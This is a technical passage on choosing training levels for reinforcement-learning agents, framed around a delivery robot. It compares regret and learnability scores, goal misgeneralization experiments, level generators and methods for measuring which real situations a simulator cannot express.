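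The buffer methods avoid a second agent by using the critic, a network that many reinforcement-learning algorithms train anyway. The critic predicts the return that the agent will collect from its current situation onwards. Positive value loss (PVL) compares this prediction with what happens next:

PVL(θ) = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ), where δₖ = rₖ + γV(oₖ₊₁) − V(oₖ).

Here T is the length of the run, rₖ is the reward at step k, V(oₖ) is the critic's prediction from the observation at that step, γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets how far ahead the comparison extends. If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the return the agent then collected minus the return the critic predicted. PVL averages these differences but counts negative ones as zero.

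A high PVL therefore means that the agent did better than the critic expected, which is different from regret. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) still uses PVL to estimate regret, and describes high scores as unexpectedly high returns. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls the estimate significantly biased because the critic's targets depend on the current policy, which may be far from the best one.

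Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces part of the prediction with a real result, the highest return R_max that the agent has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC(θ) = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) ).

This estimate is too low if the agent has never done well on the level. It is too high if the critic's predictions are too low or if R_max came from a lucky run. Mead and colleagues add that the estimate suits only tasks where the reward comes at the end. If the robot earned points along the way, the critic's prediction for the rest of the run would fall as the robot collected them, but R_max would still count the whole run, so the estimate would rise even during a perfect run.

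The table applies all three estimates to invented streets. It assumes that the reward comes at the end of a run, there is no discounting, the critic's prediction stays constant during the run, and the antagonist and protagonist are equally skilled.

| Robot's results on the street | Critic's prediction | True regret | PAIRED gap | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always earns 0.6, 1.0 is possible | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
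| Always earns 0, 1.0 is possible | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always earns 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Earns 1.0 half the time, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The regret estimates work best on streets where the robot sometimes succeeds. They are all zero on streets where it consistently falls short, which are the streets that matter most for claim B. An inaccurate critic also gives high scores to streets the robot has already mastered.

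### High scores for mastered levels

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) made it clearer how much these errors matter in practice. In *No Regrets*, they tested the usual scores on a task much closer to a delivery robot's than a grid maze is. In their simulator, JaxNav, a robot half a metre wide drives through maps 11 metres square, sensing walls with a laser scanner that reaches six metres.

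Researchers ran the best agent they had trained with prioritized level replay and MaxMC on random maps, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over ten bins of success rate, from never solved to always solved. They then ran the agent on each level again and compared two regret estimates, MaxMC and PVL, with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and only a slight one with success rate. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but its scores varied so much that mastered levels ranked alongside useful ones.

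The missing correlation with learnability is weaker evidence than it looks. On a solvable level where success earns 1 and failure 0, exact regret is 1 − p, where p is the success rate. Learnability is the same at a success rate of 20 percent as at 80 percent, so over levels spread evenly across all success rates, it has no linear correlation with exact regret either. The result for success rate is stronger evidence, because exact regret would fall linearly as the success rate rose.

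The contents of the training buffers are the clearest evidence. Averaged over training, the agent solved the median level in its buffer 96 percent of the time with prioritized level replay and PVL, and 98 percent of the time with MaxMC. In ACCEL's buffers the figures were 95 and 100 percent. Average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25. The buffers should have held the levels with the highest regret, but most of their levels had almost none. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is the cause, since it has to predict returns from a few metres of laser readings.

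The training results were correspondingly disappointing, with the regret-based methods either failing to beat domain randomization or needing substantial tuning to do so. All methods had similar average success on random solvable maps and differed clearly only on each agent's worst maps. The researchers tuned the basic learning settings for domain randomization and reused them for every method, which slightly favours the baseline. But they also spent 90 tuning runs on the extra settings of prioritized level replay and 270 on those of ACCEL.

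They also trained an agent with an oracle score, 1 − p computed only on levels known to be solvable. This is close to exact regret, but it uses information no practical method has. The agent did very well on both its worst maps and a hand-designed test set, so regret itself was a good guide to training in this simulator, and the problem was in the estimates. When the researchers also allowed unsolvable levels, the same score performed poorly because impossible maps received the highest scores. A simple path search can check whether the goal in a walled map is reachable, but developers have no such test for a street full of moving pedestrians.

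### Training on learnability instead

Rutherford and colleagues proposed dropping regret and selecting levels by learnability directly. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, works like this in JaxNav:

1. Every 50 policy updates, run the current agent on 5,000 random levels without training on them.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) for each level from the agent's success rate.
3. Keep the 100 levels with the highest values, and train on those until the next round.

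They reason that p is the chance of a successful run to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. If the delivery robot gets past some roadworks one time in ten, the learnability of those roadworks is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. At five times in ten it is 0.25, and at nine times in ten it is 0.09 again.

The levels this method selected had an average learnability of 0.22, and the agent solved them 59 percent of the time. The method did better than the practical regret-based methods and domain randomization in four test environments, although in the standard mazes the advantage was clear only on the worst levels. Using the learnability score in the older replay methods also helped, which supports the view that their scores were the main weakness. The exact formula may matter less, because on JaxNav, giving equal scores to all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 still beat every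 practical regret-based method, though by a smaller margin.

The method's extra runs would take much longer on a slower simulator than in JaxNav, where they added only a few minutes to a 42-minute training run. Each round runs 5,000 levels for 2,000 steps each, or 10 million steps in total. At the speed of the pavement simulator URBAN-SIM, one round would take between 64 and 93 minutes.

Learnability also applies only to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, success and failure. Suppose a level crossing closes at random in half of all runs and makes the delivery impossible. Even a perfect robot succeeds only half the time there, so the street gets the maximum score of 0.25 although the robot's regret is zero and more training cannot help. If outcomes are graded, p is not defined. Rutherford and colleagues suggest the variance of returns as a replacement but did not test it.

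Learnability is not an estimate of regret, so the minimax regret theorem does not cover a robot trained on streets chosen for high learnability. If a robot succeeds one time in a hundred on a solvable street, as a half-trained robot may well do in corner cases, the street has a regret of 0.99 but a learnability of about 0.01. Ten trial runs there would all fail about 90 percent of the time, giving an estimated learnability of zero.

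Other researchers adopted the score anyway in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, using it instead of PVL and MaxMC and citing the JaxNav findings as the reason. Their experiments revealed another problem with the score. The agent could ignore a level's goal and collect easy rewards elsewhere, so a low success rate did not show whether the goal was too hard or the agent was not trying to reach it. To address this, they added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's usual return.

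### A newer estimate and a generator with denser rewards

Mead and colleagues went back to estimating regret, this time from runs that go wrong. Suppose the robot averages 60 points on a street. In one run it gets past the roadworks unusually quickly, and the points it has earned so far plus the critic's prediction for the rest total 80. It then takes a wrong turn and finishes with 20. If nothing on the street is random, another policy could repeat the run until it is past the roadworks and then continue as the robot usually does, averaging 80. The best achievable return is therefore at least 80, and the robot's regret is at least 80 − 60 = 20.

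In symbols, for a deterministic level and an exact critic,

regret ≥ maxₜ [ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵏrₖ + γᵗV(sₜ) ] − V(s₀),

where s₀ is the starting state and sₜ is the state at step t. The practical score, maximised negative advantage, makes this kind of comparison from every step of the run. It looks ahead over several distances, measures how far the result fell below the highest value along the way, and averages the differences.

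A real critic can overestimate, and the lower bound then fails. For example, an impossible level might look promising to the critic halfway through and get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero on any level that the agent has never solved. This excludes impossible levels, but it also excludes every solvable street where the robot has always failed, as the older estimates do.

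The comparison uses scores on eight hand-designed mazes and 20 puzzles in the style of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The figures are solve rates averaged over eight training runs.

| Method and task | PVL | MaxMC | Maximised negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized level replay, mazes | 75% | 83% | 92% |
| ACCEL, mazes | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Prioritized level replay, Sokoban | 13% | 36% | 36% |
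| ACCEL, Sokoban | 16% | 51% | 21% |

Domain randomization solved 76 percent of the mazes and none of the puzzles. Sampling for Learnability solved 88 percent of the mazes but only 2 percent of the puzzles. No score was best in every test, so the delivery-robot team can learn little from a good result on a published benchmark about which score will work on streets.

The same researchers' generator builds each level just ahead of the agent, and is rewarded at every building step for the part of the regret estimate that arises before the next one. Agents trained this way, with maximised negative advantage as the estimate, solved 96 percent of the mazes. Their lead was greatest in large key-and-door mazes of 21 by 21 tiles, where they solved 80 percent, compared with 43 percent for prioritized level replay and 31 percent for ACCEL. Training took about four times as long as with those two methods.

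When this generator maximized PVL or MaxMC instead, its agents did no better than those trained with domain randomization, and usually did worse. A replay method can only choose among levels it encounters, which limits the damage from a bad score. A learned generator searches for levels that raise the score, probably including levels whose scores are too high. Developers who switch from a replay method to a learned generator should check the regret estimate again, even if it worked before.

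### Small gains and worn-out learners

Unlike the discrete parts of a maze, many properties of a real robot vary continuously. *Beyond Discrete Environments* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven training methods on six simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots. During training, gravity and motor gearing could vary by up to 30 percent either way (for the swimmer, viscosity replaced gravity).

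With motor gearing reduced by 22 percent, within the training range, ACCEL averaged 94 percent of the reference score and domain randomization 92 percent. In the hardest test, with gearing down 45 percent and gravity or viscosity up 33 percent, ACCEL averaged 39 percent and domain randomization 29 percent. PAIRED averaged 26 percent and scored below domain randomization for all six robots. The averages cover five random seeds, and the published tables give no error ranges, so the smaller differences may not be real.

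Chang and colleagues say the gains were smaller than they had expected. They also plotted the gravity and gearing values that each method chose and found no clear trend during training, even for ACCEL. They suggest that the hardest useful settings may not move steadily in one direction, or that the methods may not be producing a meaningful sequence of levels. Without exact regret values, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

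Training can also stall because of the learner itself. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* followed agents through billions of steps in Kinetix, a simulator that generates physics tasks of different sizes. In the largest tasks, prioritized level replay kept giving high PVL scores to levels that the agent rarely solved and was unlikely to learn from. This resembles regret stagnation, but the agent's network was also deteriorating. Its weights kept growing, its internal features became less varied, and the critic got worse at ranking situations by the returns that followed.

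The researchers then changed only the learner and kept the rule for choosing levels. They capped the size of the network's weights and trained the critic to predict a distribution over ranges of return instead of a single number. Performance improved with prioritized level replay, ACCEL, Sampling for Learnability and domain randomization, for the same amount of simulated experience. PVL scores also fell under the same scoring rule.

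When the researchers extended training on small tasks from two to five billion steps, the ordinary agent's return declined, while the stabilized agent's return continued to rise. They tested only Kinetix and one learning algorithm, and they do not claim that the growing weights caused the decline. Still, a flat training curve does not show that training has reached an equilibrium, because the agent may have lost the ability to learn from levels where it could still improve.

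### Checks on a finished training run

A reviewer should first ask for exact regret on small cases. The developers can build a miniature version of their simulator, with short streets and a few scripted pedestrians, in which a planner with full knowledge of the level can calculate the best return. They can then compare true regret with the estimate on several thousand of these streets. If the streets with the highest estimates also have high true regret, the estimate works at least at that scale. If the robot has already mastered most of the streets with the highest estimates, as in the JaxNav buffers, the adversary was not maximizing regret and the theorem's first condition failed. A good result in miniature does not guarantee one in the full simulator, where accurate estimates are harder for the critic to produce.

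On full-sized streets, the developers can train a fresh agent on one selected street at a time. They should include streets with high regret estimates, some random ones and, above all, streets where the robot always fails. The fresh agent's average return minus the robot's is a lower bound on regret, apart from sampling error. If the fresh agent reaches 0.9 on the street where both PAIRED robots score 0.6, the true regret is at least 0.3 and the estimate of zero was wrong.

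A fresh agent that does no better proves little, because it may have failed for the same reasons as the robot. Starting some of the new agents from a copy of the trained robot helps with streets that build on earlier skills. The developers should also save every success by any agent at any point in training. The method of So and colleagues uses such a record, because in a deterministic task one safe run proves that a level is feasible, while no number of failures proves that it is infeasible.

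The comparison with domain randomization needs equal computing time, not just an equal number of policy updates. In JaxNav, a run with domain randomization took 42 minutes, while the robust versions of prioritized level replay and ACCEL, which follow the theory by training only on selected levels, took 84 and 98 minutes. Liu and Chen compare methods mainly by the number of updates, which is reasonable for studying the order of levels but hides differences in computing time. Both methods should also get a similar amount of tuning. If domain randomization does equally well in the same time, searching for high-regret levels has added no measurable benefit. If it does worse, the result supports claim A, that the robot beats a baseline on named tests, but is not evidence for a bound.

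All of these checks have to cover several random seeds. On one labyrinth in Mead and colleagues' tests, agents trained with domain randomization had an average solve rate of 51 percent, with a standard error of 16 points over eight runs. With that much spread, some agents must have solved the maze almost every time and others almost never, so a single run could have suggested either that the method works or that it fails. Consistent results across five or ten seeds show that the training method is reliable, but the company will deploy one particular robot policy, and the tests on single streets have to use that one.

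Finally, the reviewer needs evidence that the adversary was still searching well when training stopped. Useful records include how many newly proposed streets were still being added to the buffer, how varied they were, and how many were solvable. A stronger test is to freeze the robot's policy and run a new search over the same level space, with a different random seed and preferably a different search method. Suppose the robot's average regret on its final training streets is 8 points, and the new search finds a street where a fresh agent earns 75 and the robot earns 45. The robot's regret on that street is at least 30, so its average regret on the training streets was at least 22 points below the worst case. The guarantee for approximate equilibria can then show, at best, that the robot is within 22 points of minimax regret. If the new search finds nothing worse, the shortfall may be small,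 but the search may also have been too weak.

The developers can test the robot's side of the game by freezing the final mix of streets and training a new network on the whole mix. If the new network has clearly lower average regret, the robot had not finished learning, possibly because of the decline seen in Kinetix. If it does no better, even though new networks trained on any single street succeed there, the remaining regret may be irreducible. In that case, more training would not remove it, and the developers would have to give the robot better sensors or accept a looser bound.

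## Checking which real situations the generator can produce

A fresh search can find a bad street that training missed, but only if the simulator can build that street. The delivery robot's developers therefore also need to know how their generated streets relate to real ones. They may say that the generator covers the town, but "coverage" can mean three things:

- Expression: some setting of the free parameters produces the situation. Suppose a dog stands on one side of the pavement and its owner on the other, with a thin lead stretched between them. If the simulator has dogs and owners but no leads, no search will ever produce this hazard.
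- Proposal: the generator produces that setting during training. The simulator may include scaffolding, rain, dusk and wheelchair users, yet never have put them all in one street.
- Fidelity: the robot behaves the same way in the simulated situation as in the real one. If wet leaves change only the colour of the simulated pavement, the robot may stop within 30 centimetres there and slide for a metre on a real street. This difference is the fidelity gap.

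More training or a better search can only help the generator propose situations it can already express. Expressing other situations requires new objects or parameters, and simulating situations faithfully requires better physics, simulated sensors or models of how people move. The minimax regret theorem avoids the problem of proposing situations by assuming an adversary that can pick any level in the level space, but practical generators cannot do this reliably.

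### Levels that random sampling never draws

Suppose that scaffolding narrows the pavement in one random street out of a hundred, that it rains at dusk in one out of a hundred, and that a wheelchair user is coming the other way in one out of a hundred. If the generator sets these conditions independently, all three coincide in one street in a million. The chance of drawing at least one such street in 100,000 is

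1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 percent. A million draws raise the chance to 63 percent, and it takes about three million to reach 95 percent. If the corner case needs a fourth condition of the same rarity, it takes about 300 million.

In about nine out of ten training runs with 100,000 draws, the generator would never produce this street, so robust prioritized level replay could not replay it. In the remaining runs, a single draw can be enough because the method can replay the street many times. But the street enters the replay buffer only if the robot already gets past some roadworks, because otherwise the estimated regret is zero.

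Domain randomization has a further problem because it trains on each street only once. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider training data in which only a share ρ of events carries useful information about safety. They assume that the remaining, ordinary events are just as noisy but contribute nothing on average. A training update computed from all the data then has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that ignores the ordinary events. If critical events make up a millionth of the data, the variance is at least a million times as large, so noise from ordinary streets can easily obscure what the robot could learn from a rare one.

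### How rare an important level can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with levels whose rarity they controlled. They studied goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, suppose the customer lives in the last house on the street in almost every generated level. A robot that learns to drive to the end of the street then delivers nearly every parcel, even though it is pursuing this proxy goal instead of the true goal of delivering to the customer. Streets where the customer lives elsewhere are called distinguishing levels, because a robot can achieve the proxy goal perfectly there while doing badly on the true one.

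One of their two theorems concerns training for the best average return. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average is within ε of the best possible. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and on each of them some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal loses more than C. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere:

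1. On ordinary levels, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, so this policy loses nothing there.
2. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance ε.
3. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of levels, so its average return is more than βC below the best possible.

Suppose the customer lives somewhere other than the end of the street in 0.5 percent of the training streets, and training gets within 0.01 of the best average return. A robot that always drives to the end meets that standard. If half of the real customers live elsewhere and each mistake lowers the return by more than 0.8, the robot's average return in the town is more than 0.4 below the best. The theorem shows only that such a policy satisfies the training objective. Whether training finds it depends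 on what the network learns most easily.

The other theorem underlies the guarantee that minimax regret policies stay within ε of the best average return in deployment, however small α is. An adversary facing the end-of-the-street robot would move the customer. For agents that cannot observe the whole level, the tolerance grows by the difference between the irreducible regret on the adversary's worst levels and the irreducible regret in deployment. No robot could get its regret below 45 points on the two identical-looking streets with a closed pavement, so they would add 45 points to the tolerance in a town that had no such streets.

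This guarantee requires a reliable reward and an agent that can train on the levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, once the adversary has identified them. Developers don't need to know the proxy goal in advance, but if the simulator always puts the customer in the last house, regret cannot reveal the fault. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that such cases may need a different approach, and cite work on agents that recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert.

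Their experiments used three tasks in which a simulated mouse moves through mazes of 13 by 13 tiles:

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Common levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
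| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key each | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the random generator from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. They trained agents with domain randomization, robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL, and tested them on 256 mazes from the distinguishing generator. They ran both regret-based methods with two estimates of regret. The practical estimate subtracted the agent's current average return from the highest return any earlier run had achieved on the level. The other used the true best return, found by searching each maze, instead of the highest earlier return.

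Domain randomization learned the wrong goal unless distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of training in the corner and key tasks, or about 1 percent in the dish task. Agents that learned the wrong goal were still competent, since they did well on ordinary mazes and, on distinguishing ones, went to the corner or the dish or hoarded keys. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 percent, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with the true best return succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero, while every other method had its own threshold. Robust prioritized level replay with the practical estimate was the least reliable of the regret-based methods.

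The runs were long and the simulators fast, so with the published settings ACCEL drew about 1.6 million random mazes in the corner and dish tasks. Even at the smallest share, 0.001 percent, it would have met about 16 distinguishing mazes, which it could then multiply. The experiment therefore shows that a good regret estimate can amplify a handful of examples. The scaffolding street is a harder case because its expected number of appearances in 100,000 draws is only 0.1.

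The thresholds also depend on the task. In the dish task, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input to make the agent more likely to pursue the proxy goal. When they encoded it only once, all methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even at small shares. These results therefore don't show that 1 percent or 10 percent is enough for streets.

Regret-based runs took about twice as long as domain randomization (80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese tasks), so domain randomization might have caught up if given equal computing time. The researchers checked this in the dish task by extending domain randomization's training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. At a share of 0.1 percent, it slowly stopped learning the wrong goal. At smaller shares, it still did worse than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million steps.

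**Edits that create rare levels.** In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change walls or move the mouse, but could not turn a common level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL could make altered copies of a distinguishing level only after the random generator had produced one. In a second version, the last of twelve edits moved the cheese to a random place, or made either keys or chests scarce with equal probability. This version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even when the random generator never produced any. A third version, in which each edited maze had the same small chance of being distinguishing as a random one, did worse than the main version.

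For the delivery robot, the developers should list what each edit can change. If edits can move bins but not add rain, only random draws can bring rain into the buffer. Edits will probably work less well for the robot than they did in the maze experiment, where editing always changed the one property that mattered. A pavement simulator may have hundreds of parameters, and an edit will rarely change the right ones together.

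**Underestimating regret can make an adversary worse than random generation.** In the key task, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels had only three chests, so agents seldom achieved a high return there by chance. The highest return recorded therefore stayed well below the true best, which made the estimated regret too low. ACCEL copied and edited the wrong mazes, and the error reduced its performance more than that of robust prioritized level replay. The same could happen with a corner case that the robot has never handled well.

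Training levels do not always have to match the real situation exactly. In another test, the researchers restricted the distinguishing mazes so that the cheese was always within a small square around the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere. Some regret-based agents still learned the right goal, while agents trained with domain randomization did badly for every size of square. But when the researchers tested individual trained agents with the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze, they found positions where the agent did not reliably reach it, so a developer cannot assume that a situation is safe because it falls between two that the agent has practised.

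### Generators that reach further

Several research groups have tried to replace or extend hand-written random generators.

**Steering a diffusion model.** A diffusion model turns random noise into a sample, usually a picture, through many small corrections. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, trained one to produce levels instead. It first learns from a large set of randomly generated levels. During the agent's training, a second network predicts the range of returns the agent would achieve on a level, and each correction then also pushes the level towards higher estimated regret. The aim is to produce levels with probability

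Λ(θ) ∝ u(θ) · exp(ω · regret(π, θ)),

where u is the uniform distribution over the level space and ω sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the scaffolding street has a regret of 0.9, all other streets have 0.1, and ω is 10. Steering makes the rare street e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely relative to the others. Its share rises from one in a million to about 0.3 percent, and 100,000 generated streets would include about 300 of them.

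This would solve the proposal problem if both networks were accurate on a street they have probably never seen. The diffusion model is trained on a random set, and by the same arithmetic as before, 100,000 examples have only a 10 percent chance of including the street. The model may still combine conditions it has seen separately, but nothing guarantees that it will. The regret estimate is the average of the agent's best few predicted outcomes minus the average of all of them, so it is zero where the agent always fails. Chung and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on unfamiliar mazes and on rough terrain for a two-dimensional walker. Their generator sets the same parameters as a random one, so it doesn't expand the range of situations the simulator can express.

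**Levels as programs.** In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a language model writes each level as a short Python program. The program can set the layout, the agent's starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal, and it produces a new layout for each run. The generator starts from a level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. The language model receives a description of that level and the agent's results, describes a new variant in words and then writes the code. A short trial run removes programs that crash. A fifth of the training always happens in the full game, so that the agent stays trained on the real task.

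In Craftax, a survival game with procedurally generated worlds, this raised the average return by 17 percent over the strongest earlier method. The agent also won some late-game fights that agents trained with other methods never won. Programs can express much more than a fixed list of parameters. If a delivery-robot team asked for a dog lead, the language model might write a program that builds one from a chain of small links. But the programs all run on a fixed engine, which limits what they can do. In Craftax that engine is the game itself, so there is no fidelity gap. A physics engine for streets is an approximation, and a trial run that doesn't crash is no evidence that a simulated lead catches a wheel as a real one would. The situations generated also depend on what the language model proposes, and nobody knows how often it would propose leads.

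Generating a large number of scenes doesn't settle these questions either. MIT News' *AI builds virtual homes where robots learn from their mistakes* describes SceneSmith, a system from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute with over 1,300 AI-generated environments for practising everyday tasks. Its coverage depends on what share of real rooms it could have produced.

**Behaviour from real crashes.** Liu and Feng say that simulations differ from reality partly because they model other road users inaccurately. Adversarial traffic is especially likely to have this problem, because the easiest way to cause a crash is to have another driver do something absurd. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the adversary more realistic by using surveillance videos of crashes. They extracted the paths of the people and vehicles involved, labelled their behaviour as safe, neutral or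 unsafe, and used these examples to refine a network that had learned from ordinary driving.

To generate a scenario, their method takes a recorded drive and replaces the path of one other vehicle. A prediction model suggests 32 possible paths. The method keeps the six that come closest to the car in training and chooses the one that most resembles known unsafe behaviour. They added this step to two existing generators, CAT and SEAL, and tested the resulting driving agents in seven settings. All figures are averages over these settings:

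| Training | Success | Crashes | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with crash data | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with crash data | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Stoler and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 9.2 percent, which is a gain in success of three to four percentage points. Crash rates hardly changed, so the benefit came almost entirely from agents leaving the road less often. One plausible reason is that less absurd adversaries gave the agents less reason to swerve. The method is useful for fidelity, but it leaves the road, the weather and everything else in the recorded scene unchanged.

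A **learned world model** is a neural network that predicts what an agent's sensors will receive next, given what the agent does. With enough training data, it can replace a hand-built simulator. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) introduced a world model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large set of videos, and generates both camera images and laser-scanner distance measurements. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. The Chinese technology company Baidu followed on 3 November 2026 with a world model called Apollo World, according to Lucia (2026) in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*.

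These models can express a much wider range of scenes, and Waymo states that its model can generate "virtually any scene". A person or search procedure still has to propose the right one. Fidelity is harder to judge than with a physics engine, because the network has learned what scenes usually look like and may get water depth or tyre grip wrong. Waymo published examples but no measurements of how closely the car's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour on real roads. It also acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations.

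One of the examples is a suburban cul-de-sac under still floodwater, with furniture floating in it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into deep floodwater on a Texas road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes the regulator's explanation that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water. Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. No public evidence shows that the simulator caused the failure, or that Waymo had tested this kind of road in it. But a simulator's ability to show a flood establishes little about how a car will handle floods, because a flooded cul-de-sac and a flooded 40-mile-an-hour road are different levels, and a car that handles one can fail on the other.

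### Measuring the missing share

The missing share is the fraction of deployment situations that the level space cannot express. Developers can estimate it by random sampling, without knowing in advance what is missing:

1. Choose a unit, such as 30 seconds of travel, and collect logs from the town where the robot will work. The logs have to include all the hours and weather in which the company plans to operate. Robots that people steer remotely can record them.
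2. Draw perhaps 400 units at random, spread over many days and streets. Nobody should swap dull units for interesting ones.
3. Decide what counts as a successful reconstruction before anyone starts. The rules might require the free width to match within 10 centimetres, along with the surface, slope, light and weather, and the movements of everyone who came within three metres.
4. Ask people who did not build the simulator to reconstruct each unit. They may use only the parameters that were open to the generator during training. If they need a new object or a new line of code, the unit counts as missing.
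5. Count the failures and note the reason for each.

If 12 of the 400 reconstructions fail, the estimated missing share is 3 percent, and the developers can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below about 4.8 percent. This calculation assumes that the units are independent. If all 400 came from one rainy Tuesday, they would not be independent, and the estimate for the town would be much less reliable.

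The result depends on the rules in step 3. With very strict rules, no simulated street matches a real one, and with very loose rules, every street matches. The developers can test a rule by varying a detail it ignores. If the robot drives differently when the kerb is five centimetres higher, the rules have to include kerb height. Two teams should also reconstruct some of the same units separately, because frequent disagreement would mean the rules are too vague.

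World models can make this check too easy to pass. Waymo's world model can convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation, so almost any logged situation would count as reconstructed. These simulations are valuable for testing, but the robot did not train on them unless the generator could propose them. Step 4 therefore has to exclude them unless the generator's inputs included footage of that kind.

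For each successful reconstruction, the developers can search the training record for a similar street. If they find one for only 300 of the 388, the simulator could represent the other 88 situations, but the generator probably never proposed them. The developers can also run the robot in the reconstructed streets and compare its behaviour with a real robot's in the same places, which gives a first indication of the fidelity gap.

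The missing share measures how often the missing situations occur, regardless of how dangerous they are. The missing 3% may be mostly harmless oddities, such as an unusual paving pattern, or it may include most of the situations in which the robot could hurt someone. Either way, it is large compared with the one failure in 10,000 deliveries that claim C allows, so any bound on the overall failure rate has to include it.

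Logs also have gaps, because remote drivers avoid streets they consider difficult and a camera may not record a glass door or a patch of ice. An observer who walks part of the route and writes down what the sensors missed can give some idea of how large these gaps are.

### Known incidents and situations nobody has seen

A random sample of 400 units has only a 4 percent chance of including a situation that occurs in one unit out of 10,000. The developers should therefore also try to reconstruct known incidents, collected from their own crashes, other companies' reports and complaints from residents. The collection should include near misses as well as crashes. Liu and Feng argue that training data needs both, since an agent also has to learn from successful avoidance.

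Waymo's recalls in 2026 would supply several entries. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs closing a ramp. At the end of November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported a recall of all 4,488 vehicles because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The equivalents on a pavement are a closed footway and a road worker with a raised hand. Both are far more ordinary than an elephant, and a simulator without hand signals would fail this test.

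A failed reconstruction proves that there is a gap and usually shows how to fix it. Suppose the developers collect 60 incidents and cannot reconstruct 12 of them. That 20 percent is not the missing share, because the collection includes only situations that went wrong, or nearly did, and that somebody noticed and recorded. It has no count of uneventful journeys for comparison. Two towns could produce the same 60 incidents even if their missing shares were 0.1 percent and 10 percent.

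Researchers also select among the crashes that were recorded. Stoler and colleagues started with roughly 1,000 crash videos and kept about 144, removing those with poor images, too little footage before the crash, or collisions that nobody could have avoided. These choices were sensible for training, but the remaining crashes are not typical even of the original videos. The collection also stops being a useful test once developers add each incident to the simulator, because they can then reconstruct all 60 even if the simulator is just as likely as before to lack the next incident. Keeping some incidents from the simulator's developers delays this problem.

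Neither method covers situations that nobody has seen. Even if all 400 random reconstructions succeed, the missing share could still be as high as 0.75 percent at the same level of confidence. A situation that occurs once in 100,000 units has a 0.4 percent chance of being in the sample, but a fleet that travels a million units a year will meet it about ten times a year.

The Good–Turing method estimates how much a sample has left out by counting the types of situation that appear exactly once, though it cannot identify what is missing. If reviewers sort the 400 units into types and find 20 types with a single example, then about 20/400, or 5 percent, of future units will belong to types not in the sample. The simulator can probably express some of these types but not others. The estimate also assumes that the town stays the same. A new kind of rental scooter, a redesigned crossing or the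 first heavy snow in ten years can add situations absent from every log, so the developers have to repeat the sampling for as long as the robot is in use.

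## Correcting for rare conditions that training makes common

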